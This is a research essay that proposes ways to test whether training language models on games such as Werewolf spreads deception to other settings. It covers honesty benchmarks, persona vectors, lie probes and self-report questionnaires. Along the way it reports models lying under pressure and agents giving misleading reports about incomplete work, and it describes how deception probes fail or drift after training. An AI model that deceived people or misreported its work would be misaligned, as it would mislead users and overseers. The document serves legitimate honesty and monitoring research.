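| Assistant with no reason to lie | BeHonest's known questions | Share answered correctly | 88.3% (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) |
| Agent reporting on its work | File review | Share of incomplete runs with a misleading report | 59–96%, depending on the model |

A starting score near the maximum leaves little room to detect a rise. Qwen3.6-27B already deceives in 86% of its Four Bridges runs, so the version in which everyone knows that somebody is informed might be more sensitive. Llama-3-8B leaves no room for a rise on another part of BeHonest, where the model can help or mislead a burglar, because it lied every time in all four tasks. GPT-4o lied every time to protect valuables from a burglar but never helped one mislead the police. For a model like GPT-4o, the police task could show whether game training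 had made it less selective about when it lies.

### Separating willingness from ability

A rise in any of these scores could mean that the model has become more willing to deceive or better at it. To separate the two, researchers can run three versions of each test, one with no instruction about honesty, one that tells the model to be honest and one that tells it to deceive. The first version shows what the model does by default, and the last shows how well it deceives when told to.

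An invented example uses the share of house buyers who end up believing something false:

| Instruction | Before training | After: more able | After: more willing | After: ignores requests for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Be honest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Deceive | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The last column would be the most worrying, because an operator couldn't fix the problem by asking for honesty. A measure of how well models deceive has to include the effect on the listener, since most models will produce a falsehood if told to and counting falsehoods would reveal little about their ability. MASK can show whether a model follows the instruction, but it has no listener whose beliefs could change, so the house and bargaining tests measure ability better.

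Instructions affect how models score. Abdulhai and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive in Deal or No Deal raised the models' scores by more than 0.6 on the 0–1 scale. Ren and colleagues found that adding a request for honesty to MASK's prompts raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 points.

But telling a model to be honest doesn't guarantee the most honest behaviour it is capable of. In the house task, where lower scores are better, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75, while what appears to be the same model scored 0.67 with no instruction. Gemma-2-27B improved from 0.48 to 0.33 with the instruction. Because models respond so differently, researchers should compare how each model responds to the instruction before and after training.

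Researchers should also run every test with and without game wording. In the plain version of the house task, the model is a seller talking to a buyer. In the game version, it is Player 2, who wins the round if Player 1 agrees to a visit. The facts and the reason to mislead stay the same. With three instructions and two wordings, each item has six versions, so one pass through the public MASK items produces 6,000 pressured answers.

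Suppose that with plain wording, the lie rate rises by 2 points for the Minion and 1 point for the informed villager, and with game wording it rises by 15 and 4 points. The estimate of spread is the difference between the two roles, so it is 1 point with plain wording and 11 points with game wording. This suggests that the deception appears mostly when the wording resembles a game.

Some of that 11-point rise might be harmless, since the word "game" can imply that the other player has agreed to be fooled. A third wording could keep the numbered speakers, the private information and the vote but move them to a hiring committee, where nobody has agreed to be fooled. A rise under that wording would be much harder to dismiss as harmless.

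### When the model treats the test as fiction

A model that plays a lying press aide may not be trying to deceive anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem with MASK in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. In one item, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its character's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that the documents were secure. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

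Researchers asked several Google models whether system prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark looked like ones they would see in real use. As a control, they showed the models prompts from real applications. Every model except Gemma rated most categories of MASK prompt much less plausible than the real ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the job of the person who would write each prompt, it often picked an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely did so for the real ones.

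This objection is unusually serious for game training because playing Werewolf is practice at role-play. A trained model might play the press aide more fully and get a worse MASK score, while treating real users exactly as before. Comparing the Minion with the informed villager, which also gets practice at role-play, removes some of this effect but not all of it, since only the Minion has practised playing a deceitful character.

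Ren and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios and placeholder names such as "ABC Company". They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true. Its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could recognise its statements as false, but it doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that had been playing a role could also admit this afterwards.

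Despite this objection, a rise in lying during role-play would matter for some uses, even if it didn't reflect a general disposition to lie. If a company has a model play a salesman for real customers, the model's lies deceive those customers even if it is only acting. But the rise couldn't support the claim that the model had become less honest with everyone.

The most direct remedy is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether each test prompt looks like something from real use. Researchers can mix in genuine prompts to measure how often the model rates those as real. They can then check whether lying also rises on the test items rated as realistic. They should use the starting model's ratings to select these items, so that every group has the same set. The trained models should rate the items too, because game training may change which prompts they treat as fiction.

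The question itself may introduce the idea of a test, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Asking who probably wrote the prompt is less leading. An evaluator can also follow a false answer with "You can stop roleplaying now" and then ask about the fact again. If the model repeats the falsehood even though the user plainly wants to end the role-play, role-play becomes a less convincing explanation. If the model corrects itself, the earlier answer could have been either role-play or a lie.

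A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. If a pressure prompt has changed the model's belief, the model isn't lying when it contradicts the answer it gave earlier to a neutral prompt. Test items that put the relevant facts in the prompt reduce this risk, as long as nothing else in the prompt casts doubt on them.

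Researchers can also vary what the listener knows. If the buyer already has an inspector's report showing that the house has no garage, a seller who is trying to mislead should change tactics. A model that keeps insisting there is a garage may just have picked up a habit of denial from the game. Intent to mislead and habitual denial would both count as spread, but they lead to different predictions about where the behaviour will turn up next.

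A model that recognises a test can lie either less or more than it otherwise would. Casey and colleagues expect models to hide less when they suspect an evaluation, which would make the measured deception rates too low. But in a scenario that looks like fiction, the same suspicion might make lying seem harmless and raise the rate. Comparing two groups doesn't remove this bias if one has become better at spotting tests. The problem is probably smallest in the file review, which looks like ordinary work, though a capable model might recognise even that as a test. If the Minion became less honest in its work reports as well as on MASK, role-play would be unlikely to explain the whole change.

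### What existing comparisons suggest

Nobody appears to have run this set of tests before and after game training, but two studies offer indirect evidence. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared models' honesty with their success as impostors. They built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, had 12 vision-language models play 1,152 matches, and ran the public MASK items on each model.

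More honest models won slightly less often as impostors, but the relationship was too weak to rely on. Each additional 10 points of MASK honesty multiplied the odds of an impostor win by 0.918, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.06. For a model that wins half its impostor games, that would lower the win rate to about 48%, though the data are consistent with anything from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty may be larger than this interval suggests, because the calculation uses 1,152 matches but only 12 honesty scores. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemma4-26B had similar honesty scores, 58 and 55, yet Kimi won 66.7% of its impostor games and Gemma won 36.5%.

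A weak relationship makes sense because winning measures ability, while MASK mostly measures willingness to lie. Winning also took much more than lying. In another set of matches, impostor wins were most closely associated with killing without witnesses and fleeing afterwards, and had almost no association with making up an alibi.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the 12 models have different histories and Ahn and colleagues didn't train any of them as impostors. Game training could make all of them less honest without creating a correlation between honesty and winning. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that game training reduces honesty, since whatever made some models more honest might also have made them worse at the game.

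The other evidence comes from Four Bridges, where Casey and colleagues tried two existing methods for making models more honest. Steering shifts the model's internal activations in an honest direction while it writes. CATCH trains the model's weights on honest answers while deliberately disturbing its inputs. Both methods were developed on scenarios in which models report on themselves. In Four Bridges, Qwen3.6-27B behaved deceptively in 86% of runs with neither method, 0% with the strongest steering and 6% after CATCH, with 49 runs in each condition.

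That is a large change, and it suggests that honesty in the game has something in common with honesty elsewhere. This makes spread in the other direction more plausible but can't show that it happens. Steering doesn't train the model, and CATCH trains for honesty across different situations, while a model trained to play a werewolf learns to lie in one situation where lying is allowed. A model could learn a general rule in favour of honesty from CATCH and only a narrow exception from Werewolf. Casey and colleagues also tested only one model this way, and both methods draw on the same data.

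A change made elsewhere can move the Four Bridges score by 80 points or more, so the game can detect at least some changes in honesty, though it could still miss a small decline.

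## Measuring a shift in the model's persona

Honesty tests only cover the situations their designers thought to include. A model trained on Werewolf might pass them all even if its persona has changed, and users would notice the change only when a new situation revealed it. Researchers can look for this shift in the model's internal activations or in its answers to questions about itself.

There is some evidence that a change in a model's character can be detected internally while its behaviour still looks normal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. With only 5% bad code or health advice, the models gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but an internal signal that the researchers call a "toxic persona" had risen substantially. Models trained on more bad data also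 gave misaligned answers. Because each mixture was used to train a separate model, the result doesn't show that the signal would rise before misaligned answers appeared in a single training run.

A persona measure can also suggest that a change is confined to the game. If a signal for deception rises when the prompt resembles Werewolf but stays flat when a user asks for a recipe, the model has probably learned to play a liar in game-like settings without becoming more deceptive in general.

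### From contrasting prompts to a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used such vectors for traits including sycophancy and "evil". According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors predicted the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced and could also control them.

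Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the method to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions to be altruistic and five not to be. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged Qwen's activations over the words of each answer and subtracted the average for the non-altruistic answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

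For deception, the same subtraction gives

*v* = *μ*(deceptive) − *μ*(honest),

where each *μ* is the average activation over one kind of answer. If *h* is a model's average activation on some other text, its score is the projection of *h* onto *v*:

*s* = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|.

(Sun and Zhang leave out the division by the length of *v*, which only changes the scale.)

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose the honest answers average (1, 2) and the deceptive ones (4, 6), so *v* is (3, 4) and its length is 5. On neutral text, the starting model averages (2, 2), which gives a score of (2 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 2.8. After training, the Minion averages (3, 3) and scores 4.2, while the informed villager, its control, averages (2.5, 2.5) and scores 3.5. The Minion has moved 1.4 towards deception and the villager 0.7. The difference, 0.7, is the estimated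 effect of learning to deceive, and it equals 14% of the distance between the honest and deceptive averages.

The prompt alone can change this score. When Sun and Zhang told the model to be altruistic, its projection rose within the same game without any training. Assigning the werewolf role in the prompt would probably raise even the original model's deception score, so the main comparison has to use prompts with no game in them.

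They also found that the directions for the model's own altruism and for the altruism it expected from others were partly different. A study of Werewolf could likewise use one vector for deceiving people and another for expecting people to deceive. The game might make a model suspicious of everybody without making it lie more, and a single vector might not separate the two effects.

The study could also measure traits other than deception. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) lists 53 traits, including "opportunistic" and "collaborative", with 40 questions to bring out each one. If the Minion shifted only on deception, that would suggest a narrower change than if it had also become more opportunistic and less collaborative.

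### Persona features

A persona vector can only measure a trait chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found persona features through a more open search with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

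Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They tested 1,000 features by adding each one to the original model's activations, then kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest was the toxic persona feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

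For games, a feature other than the toxic persona may be more useful. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that they trained to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but was more deceptive than its control on a test about tool use. The toxic persona was more active in this model, but adding that feature to ordinary GPT-4o didn't increase deception about tools. Deception did increase when they added a feature that is most active when one character lies to another. A Werewolf study that tracked only the toxic persona could therefore miss the kind of deception it was designed to detect.

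Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with a matched control. They compared a model trained on subtly harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same field. For each feature *i*, the shift is

Δ*i* = *Zi*(harmful) − *Zi*(good),

where *Z* is the feature's average activation on the same prompts. In a game study, the Minion would replace the model trained on harmful advice and the informed villager would replace the other.

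Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play rose in the misaligned models, while features for refusing requests and for the assistant's identity fell. After training on Werewolf, a rise in role-play features would be weak evidence of a persona shift, because every role involves some acting. A rise in manipulation features in the model trained as the Minion, but not in the one trained as the informed villager, would be stronger evidence.

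However, most of the 200 features that rose most had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and the size of a feature's rise didn't predict whether adding it would make a model misbehave. The features that changed most are therefore only candidate causes of misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues also trained with a single seed, so some of the smaller shifts may not recur. Their study used existing autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the proposed starting model for the game experiment, so researchers wouldn't need to train their own.

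### Applying the measures to game training

Researchers should calculate the persona directions on the starting model and keep them fixed. If they recalculated the directions for each trained model, a score could change because the directions had changed, even if the model's persona hadn't. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect fixed directions to keep working. Vectors from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished chat model, which had presumably changed far more than a model would during a few hundred updates on Werewolf.

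The prompts that define the deception vector should be about everyday matters, such as a late delivery or a mistake at work, because a vector built from Werewolf speeches might partly measure talk about Werewolf.

Every model should then process the same neutral texts, because a model that had only learned to write shorter answers might otherwise get a different score. Scoring the models' own answers too could detect a persona that may appear only when the model is writing. A second set of texts with hidden roles and votes would show whether the change depends on cues from the game.

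The next table gives the most likely interpretation of each result. "Rises" means the score or lie rate rises more for the Minion than for the informed villager.

| Deception score on neutral texts | Deception score on game-like texts | Lie rate outside the game | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | A general change of character |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | An early warning, or a vector that no longer measures deception |
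| Flat | Rises | Flat | A change tied to the game |
| Flat | Flat | Rises | A narrow habit of lying, or a kind of deception the vector misses |

None of these readings shows that the direction causes the lying. To test that, researchers can subtract the Minion's extra shift (0.7 along *v* in the numerical example) from its activations while it answers the honesty tests. If the lie rate falls to the informed villager's level while the model's neutral answers stay the same, the shift probably contributed to the lying. If so, adding 0.7 along *v* to the informed villager's activations should make it lie more. Adding a much larger amount would be less informative, because almost any model might lie if its activations were moved far enough in a deceptive direction.

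A random direction of the same size should have little effect. Vetter and colleagues ran a similar check on three models, using 50 features per model drawn at random from those that had risen most. At their best settings, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features picked by meaning. It also helps to limit the share of incoherent answers, which Wang and colleagues capped at 10%.

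Subtracting a direction can fail to reduce a behaviour even if adding it increases that behaviour. In a game where Sun and Zhang's model had 100 dollars to share, pushing it towards altruism raised the average gift from 15 dollars to 55. Pushing it away from altruism had a weak effect, and a strong push away increased the gift. So if subtracting the deception vector leaves the Minion's lie rate unchanged, the vector may still contribute to the lying.

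The best direction for detecting deception in a model may not be the best one for steering it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two kinds of direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, the direction from a trained classifier was better at detection and the difference of averages was better at steering, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. A study that uses one direction for both detection and steering may therefore get a false negative on one of them.

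Researchers should score the steered model's actions as well as its words. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, steering the model towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving but made it send less money to a partner who had betrayed it. A judge that read only the explanations would have missed the drop in money sent.

### Lie probes on Among Us

A persona score describes a model's general tendency, while a lie probe tries to identify individual lies. The probe is a classifier that takes the model's activations on a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is deceptive:

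*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on Phi-4 with simple material and tested them on Among Us. One training set consisted of factual questions and answers with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. Another was RepEng, an existing set of contrasting examples. The probes had seen nothing from the game, but they transferred remarkably well. The table gives AUROCs for the RepEng probe, depending on how much of the text it could use:

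| Text available to the probe | All actions | Speeches only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Also the model's private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Also the current game information | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Also the system prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe did poorly on actions alone because 77% of them involved no speech. A move to another room may do little to distinguish an impostor from a crewmate. The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive because the prompt reveals the player's role.

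The same problem affects the other rows to some extent. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that their deception label almost coincides with the label "impostor", and that a probe might work by detecting the role. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, so a better test would compare true and false statements by the same impostor. Without that comparison, the high score for speeches is good evidence that the probe detects who is playing the deceptive role, but weaker evidence that it detects when that player is lying.

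They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature for promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But when they used the best features to steer Llama-3.3-70B, the impostors either behaved as usual or, under stronger steering, began to hallucinate. Evidently, a feature can track deception in this game without being useful for reducing it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso only prompted their models, and they leave open whether models that become better at deception remain detectable with simple probes.

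### When detectors meet a different kind of lie

A probe that does well on Among Us may be almost useless on the honesty tests outside the game. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They trained the default probe on pairs in which the model states the same fact twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe would have to learn the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true.

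This probe's average AUROC was only 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, similar to the result for speeches in Among Us. On the known-facts items from MASK it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A study that used it to compare MASK answers before and after Werewolf training could easily get the direction of the change wrong.

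Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer (2.7%) or the facts in the training set (2.5%). Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK items to 0.697. Picking the best instructions for each of the ten sets raised the average to 0.797, but they could do this only after seeing the results, so the figure is optimistic for a new kind of deception.

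*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of detector. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship partners, collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false claims about facts and deliberate underperformance. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied, rather than training a probe on activations. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds.

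Detectors transferred between kinds of deception that were similar on the surface. Those trained on one false denial of an ability worked well on deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretending to be unable to do something, while those trained on factual lies failed on role-play. A detector trained on werewolf speeches might likewise learn to recognize how werewolves talk in the game but learn little that helps it detect lies to a customer.

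Some of the failure may come from the labels, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, that some "lies" are reflexes, and that a role-play prompt may change what the model believes. A study of deception learned in games would face all of these problems.

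The results for both kinds of detector suggest using several probes and testing each one on the model's own lies before game training. A probe that can't separate lies from honest answers on MASK before training shouldn't be used to interpret MASK results after it.

### Checking a probe after game training

Even a probe that works on the starting model can give misleading results after training. Suppose it initially gives honest statements an average score of −2 and lies an average of +2, with a cut-off of 0. Werewolf training then shifts all the activations, raising the averages to +1 and +5. The probe still ranks lies above honest statements just as well, but it now flags most honest statements as lies. Anyone who counted flags would conclude that the model had become far more deceptive.

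Frozen probes often keep working after ordinary kinds of training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this for models trained to imitate a reasoning model, and cites Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), who found that probes from base models often work on the chat versions. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for the authorship of a text transferred between base and finished models with little loss while the models were reading. But at the last position before the answer, the information was harder to decode after training in four of the six model families, even with probes fitted to each version. Lying happens when a model answers, so the result for that last position may be more relevant.

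A frozen probe can also fail completely. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model's activations on harmful text drifted across a probe's fixed boundary until the probe stopped flagging the text. However, that model was trained directly against the probe, which would not be the case in Werewolf training.

The check is simple enough to run on every group. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers a precedent for the first half of the check. It tested its belief probes on held-out data, where they reached AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966, before applying them to fine-tuned models. For Werewolf, each trained model should also state facts it knows, sometimes when instructed to be honest and sometimes when instructed to lie. The researchers then run the frozen probe on the activations from these statements and fit a fresh probe to the same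 activations.

If the frozen probe still ranks the statements well, and honest statements get the same average score as before, its results are probably comparable. If all the scores have shifted, the researchers need a new cut-off. If only the fresh probe works, the signal is still there but has moved, and a change in the frozen probe's score is weak evidence about honesty. The persona vector needs the same check, because a general drift in activations could raise its score too.

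Instructed lies may be easier to detect than the lies a Minion tells without being told to, so passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. The positive control, a model trained to lie to users, doesn't fully solve the problem. Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model to lie more may only teach it a reflex. A probe could detect the reflex but miss a plan to mislead somebody, or detect the plan but miss the reflex.

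### Asking the model about itself

Questionnaires avoid these technical problems because they need no access to activations, which also allows comparisons with closed models. However, a model's answers about its character may not closely reflect how it behaves.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically). They fine-tuned seven base models in eight ways each, producing 56 models. The training data paired items from personality questionnaires with the most extreme answer, such as strong agreement with a Machiavellian statement. One data set had only 36 items. "Light" versions learned the opposite answers.

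The researchers then gave the models a different questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data. They also ran a deception task in which the model sends a message to another player. In three of the trials, a lie earns the sender more and leaves the receiver with less.

| Fine-tuning | Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | Lies told in three trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 1.03 |
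| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 1.43 |
| All three traits | 3.99 | 1.44 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 1.53 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 1.62 |

Every dark version described itself as more Machiavellian than the original models and told more lies, which supports using a questionnaire as a rough warning sign. But among the dark versions, higher Machiavellianism scores went with fewer lies. This reversal may be due to chance, because the differences between the dark versions are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the score could rank game-trained models by how much they lie.

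The light versions averaged 1.89 across the three traits, compared with 2.73 for the original models, so the questionnaire can detect shifts in both directions. However, Lulla and colleagues trained on self-descriptions and then measured behaviour, while a game study would train behaviour and look for a change in self-description. The link may be weaker in that direction. A model could learn to lie well as a Minion and still describe itself as honest, either because the skill is confined to the game or because the self-description is also a lie.

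It makes sense to give the questionnaire in a fresh conversation and repeat it many times. An open question, such as how the model would handle a mistake its user hadn't noticed, could reveal traits a scale from 1 to 5 misses.

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can also search that reasoning for mentions of a persona that nobody asked about. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice, its reasoning mentioned personas other than ChatGPT substantially more often than when they rewarded good advice. One model referred to a "bad boy" persona. After Werewolf training, researchers could easily search the model's reasoning on ordinary coding tasks for mentions of hidden roles, suspects and votes. If the Minion reasoned about staying hidden while fixing a user's code, it would be hard to argue that the skill had stayed inside the game.

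## Testing whether the model gets better at detecting lies

A study that tests only for dishonesty can show whether game training did harm, but it can't show a benefit. The most plausible benefit is that the model gets better at detecting lies. A company that runs thousands of coding agents, for example, could use such a model to catch agents that report work they never did. If Werewolf training improved the model's lie detection but also raised its own lie rate by two percentage points, the developer would need to measure both effects to decide whether the training was worth it.

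### What models learn to detect inside the games

The best evidence of improvement comes from a task in which the model reads part of a game transcript instead of playing. Zhang and colleagues rewarded models for working out the players' hidden teams or roles from the transcript. Over training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 on hidden teams in Avalon, and from about 0.46 to 0.65 on the werewolves in Werewolf. The other models with completed runs gained 6 to 11 percentage points in Avalon and 9 to 21 in Werewolf. Four repetitions of the Werewolf experiment with different seeds all showed gains, but these ranged from 15 to 36 points.

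The model also seems to have learned to use evidence as it builds up. In a Werewolf run with Qwen2.5-7B, the score for identifying the wolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day of the game and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. If the model had only learned to format its answers properly, the gains should have been about the same on both days.

A model can sometimes work out who is evil from the mission results alone, without judging whether anybody is lying. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Avalon with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on one that also fails. Each pair must contain an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve, who went on neither mission, must be good.

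Their own Avalon agent relies heavily on this kind of inference. A separate probabilistic model estimates how likely each player is to be evil, using a network trained on more than 100,000 games recorded without any dialogue. A language model reads the chat but can only nudge those estimates. The agent won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players. Getting better at inferring roles in a game is therefore weak evidence that a model would be better at judging a witness statement, which offers no missions or votes to reason from.

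Golechha and Garriga-Alonso measured detection through wins in Among Us. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for playing as an impostor and one for playing as a crewmate. For an impostor with rating *R*(i) and crewmates with an average rating of *R*(c), the expected chance of an impostor win is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(c) − *R*(i)) / 400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates who average 1500 is expected to win 64% of the time (*E* = 0.64), so a win adds about 12 points to its rating and a loss subtracts about 20. The crewmates' detection ratings change in a similar way.

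An Among Us experiment covered 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. The frontier reasoning models were much better at deceiving than the rest, but smaller models and models without this reasoning training were about as good at detection. Both ratings are relative to the average model in the group, so they don't show that models are better at deceiving than at detecting. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, so the detection rating partly measures how efficiently a model completes tasks. A better measure for a study of game training would be how often a crewmate votes for a real impostor.

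### More suspicion is not better detection

Playing Werewolf could teach a model to distrust everybody. The model would then catch more lies and score higher on some lie-detection tests, even if it were no better at telling lies from truths. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made under uncertainty, measures that ability separately from the readiness to call something a lie.

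Imagine that the model gives every statement a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. Lies get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. The hit rate *H* is the share of lies that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of true statements that it flags. The distance between the two groups is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(85%) is 1.04. A model that guesses has a *d*′ of 0. The position of the cut-off is

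*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2,

which is negative when the model leans towards calling statements lies.

In this invented example, training raises the hit rate from 70% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 30% to 50%:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged (*H*) | 70% | 85% |
| True statements flagged (*F*) | 30% | 50% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
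| Cut-off (*c*) | 0 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy when 80% of statements are lies | 70% | 78% |
| Accuracy when 50% of statements are lies | 70% | 67.5% |

The model has only lowered its cut-off for calling a statement a lie, without getting any better at distinguishing lies from truths. Its accuracy still rises by 8 points on a test set in which 80% of the statements are lies, but falls slightly on a balanced set.

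Lies are often rare outside a test, and the change would then do damage by flagging many more honest people. Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims, 100 of them false. Before training, the model catches 70 of the false claims and wrongly flags 570 honest customers. After training, it catches 85 and wrongly flags 950.

Something like this indiscriminate suspicion already appears in models that have had no game training. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games of Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it had been deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. When listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker's own label agreed 71–73% of the time. Flagging statements at random would have produced about 69% agreement, because speakers labelled 69% of all their statements deceptive. The AUROC of the listeners'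 suspicion scores was only 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. Listeners flagged the Seer, who is on the village side, slightly more often than they flagged the werewolves (62% against 60%).

The paper's table of correct and incorrect judgements implies a hit rate of about 57% and a false-alarm rate of about 44%, which gives a *d*′ of roughly 0.33. These figures are approximate because the table's counts don't match the paper's reported overall accuracy. The speakers' labels are also a questionable record of the truth, since villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves did.

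Game training could make this bias worse, depending on how the reward is calculated. In early Avalon runs with DeepSeek-7B, Zhang and colleagues found that shaping the reward could make a model better at catching evil players but less accurate on good ones. They switched to a reward for plain accuracy to avoid this. But plain accuracy has the opposite weakness, because most players in Avalon are good. In a six-player game with two evil players, a model that calls everybody good is right 67% of the time.

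For Werewolf, they score a list of suspects by its F1, which combines the share of suspects who really are wolves (precision) with the share of wolves who are on the list (recall). Consider a villager in a nine-player game with three werewolves who simply lists all eight other players. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of

2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55.

Zhang's trained villagers scored between 0.52 and 0.64 against nine opponents, so those scores alone wouldn't rule out that they simply suspected everyone. The votes are more convincing evidence against this, because the village can exile only one player at a time and the trained villagers exiled between 62% and 91% of the wolves. Zhang and colleagues also mention that trained players could still make repetitive accusations and change their suspicions abruptly, which would be a drawback in a model that reviews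 customers' claims.

### A lie-detection test with no game in it

Each test item should be a statement that the researchers know to be true or false but the model can't check from memory. A model can flag the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it knows geography. A better item is a supplier's claim that a parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday. Half of these items could also include a second document, such as a delivery log, to check the statement against. If the model improved only on the items with a second document, that would suggest it had become better at comparing evidence, which is useful but different from noticing how liars talk.

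The test set should contain equal numbers of lies and truths, so that a model can't score better just by becoming more suspicious or more trusting. The speakers and topics should be new, and the items shouldn't mention players, roles, suspects or votes. Each speaker should contribute both lies and truths. Otherwise the model could learn which speakers tend to lie without learning to identify individual lies. Probes that distinguish impostors from crewmates have the same problem.

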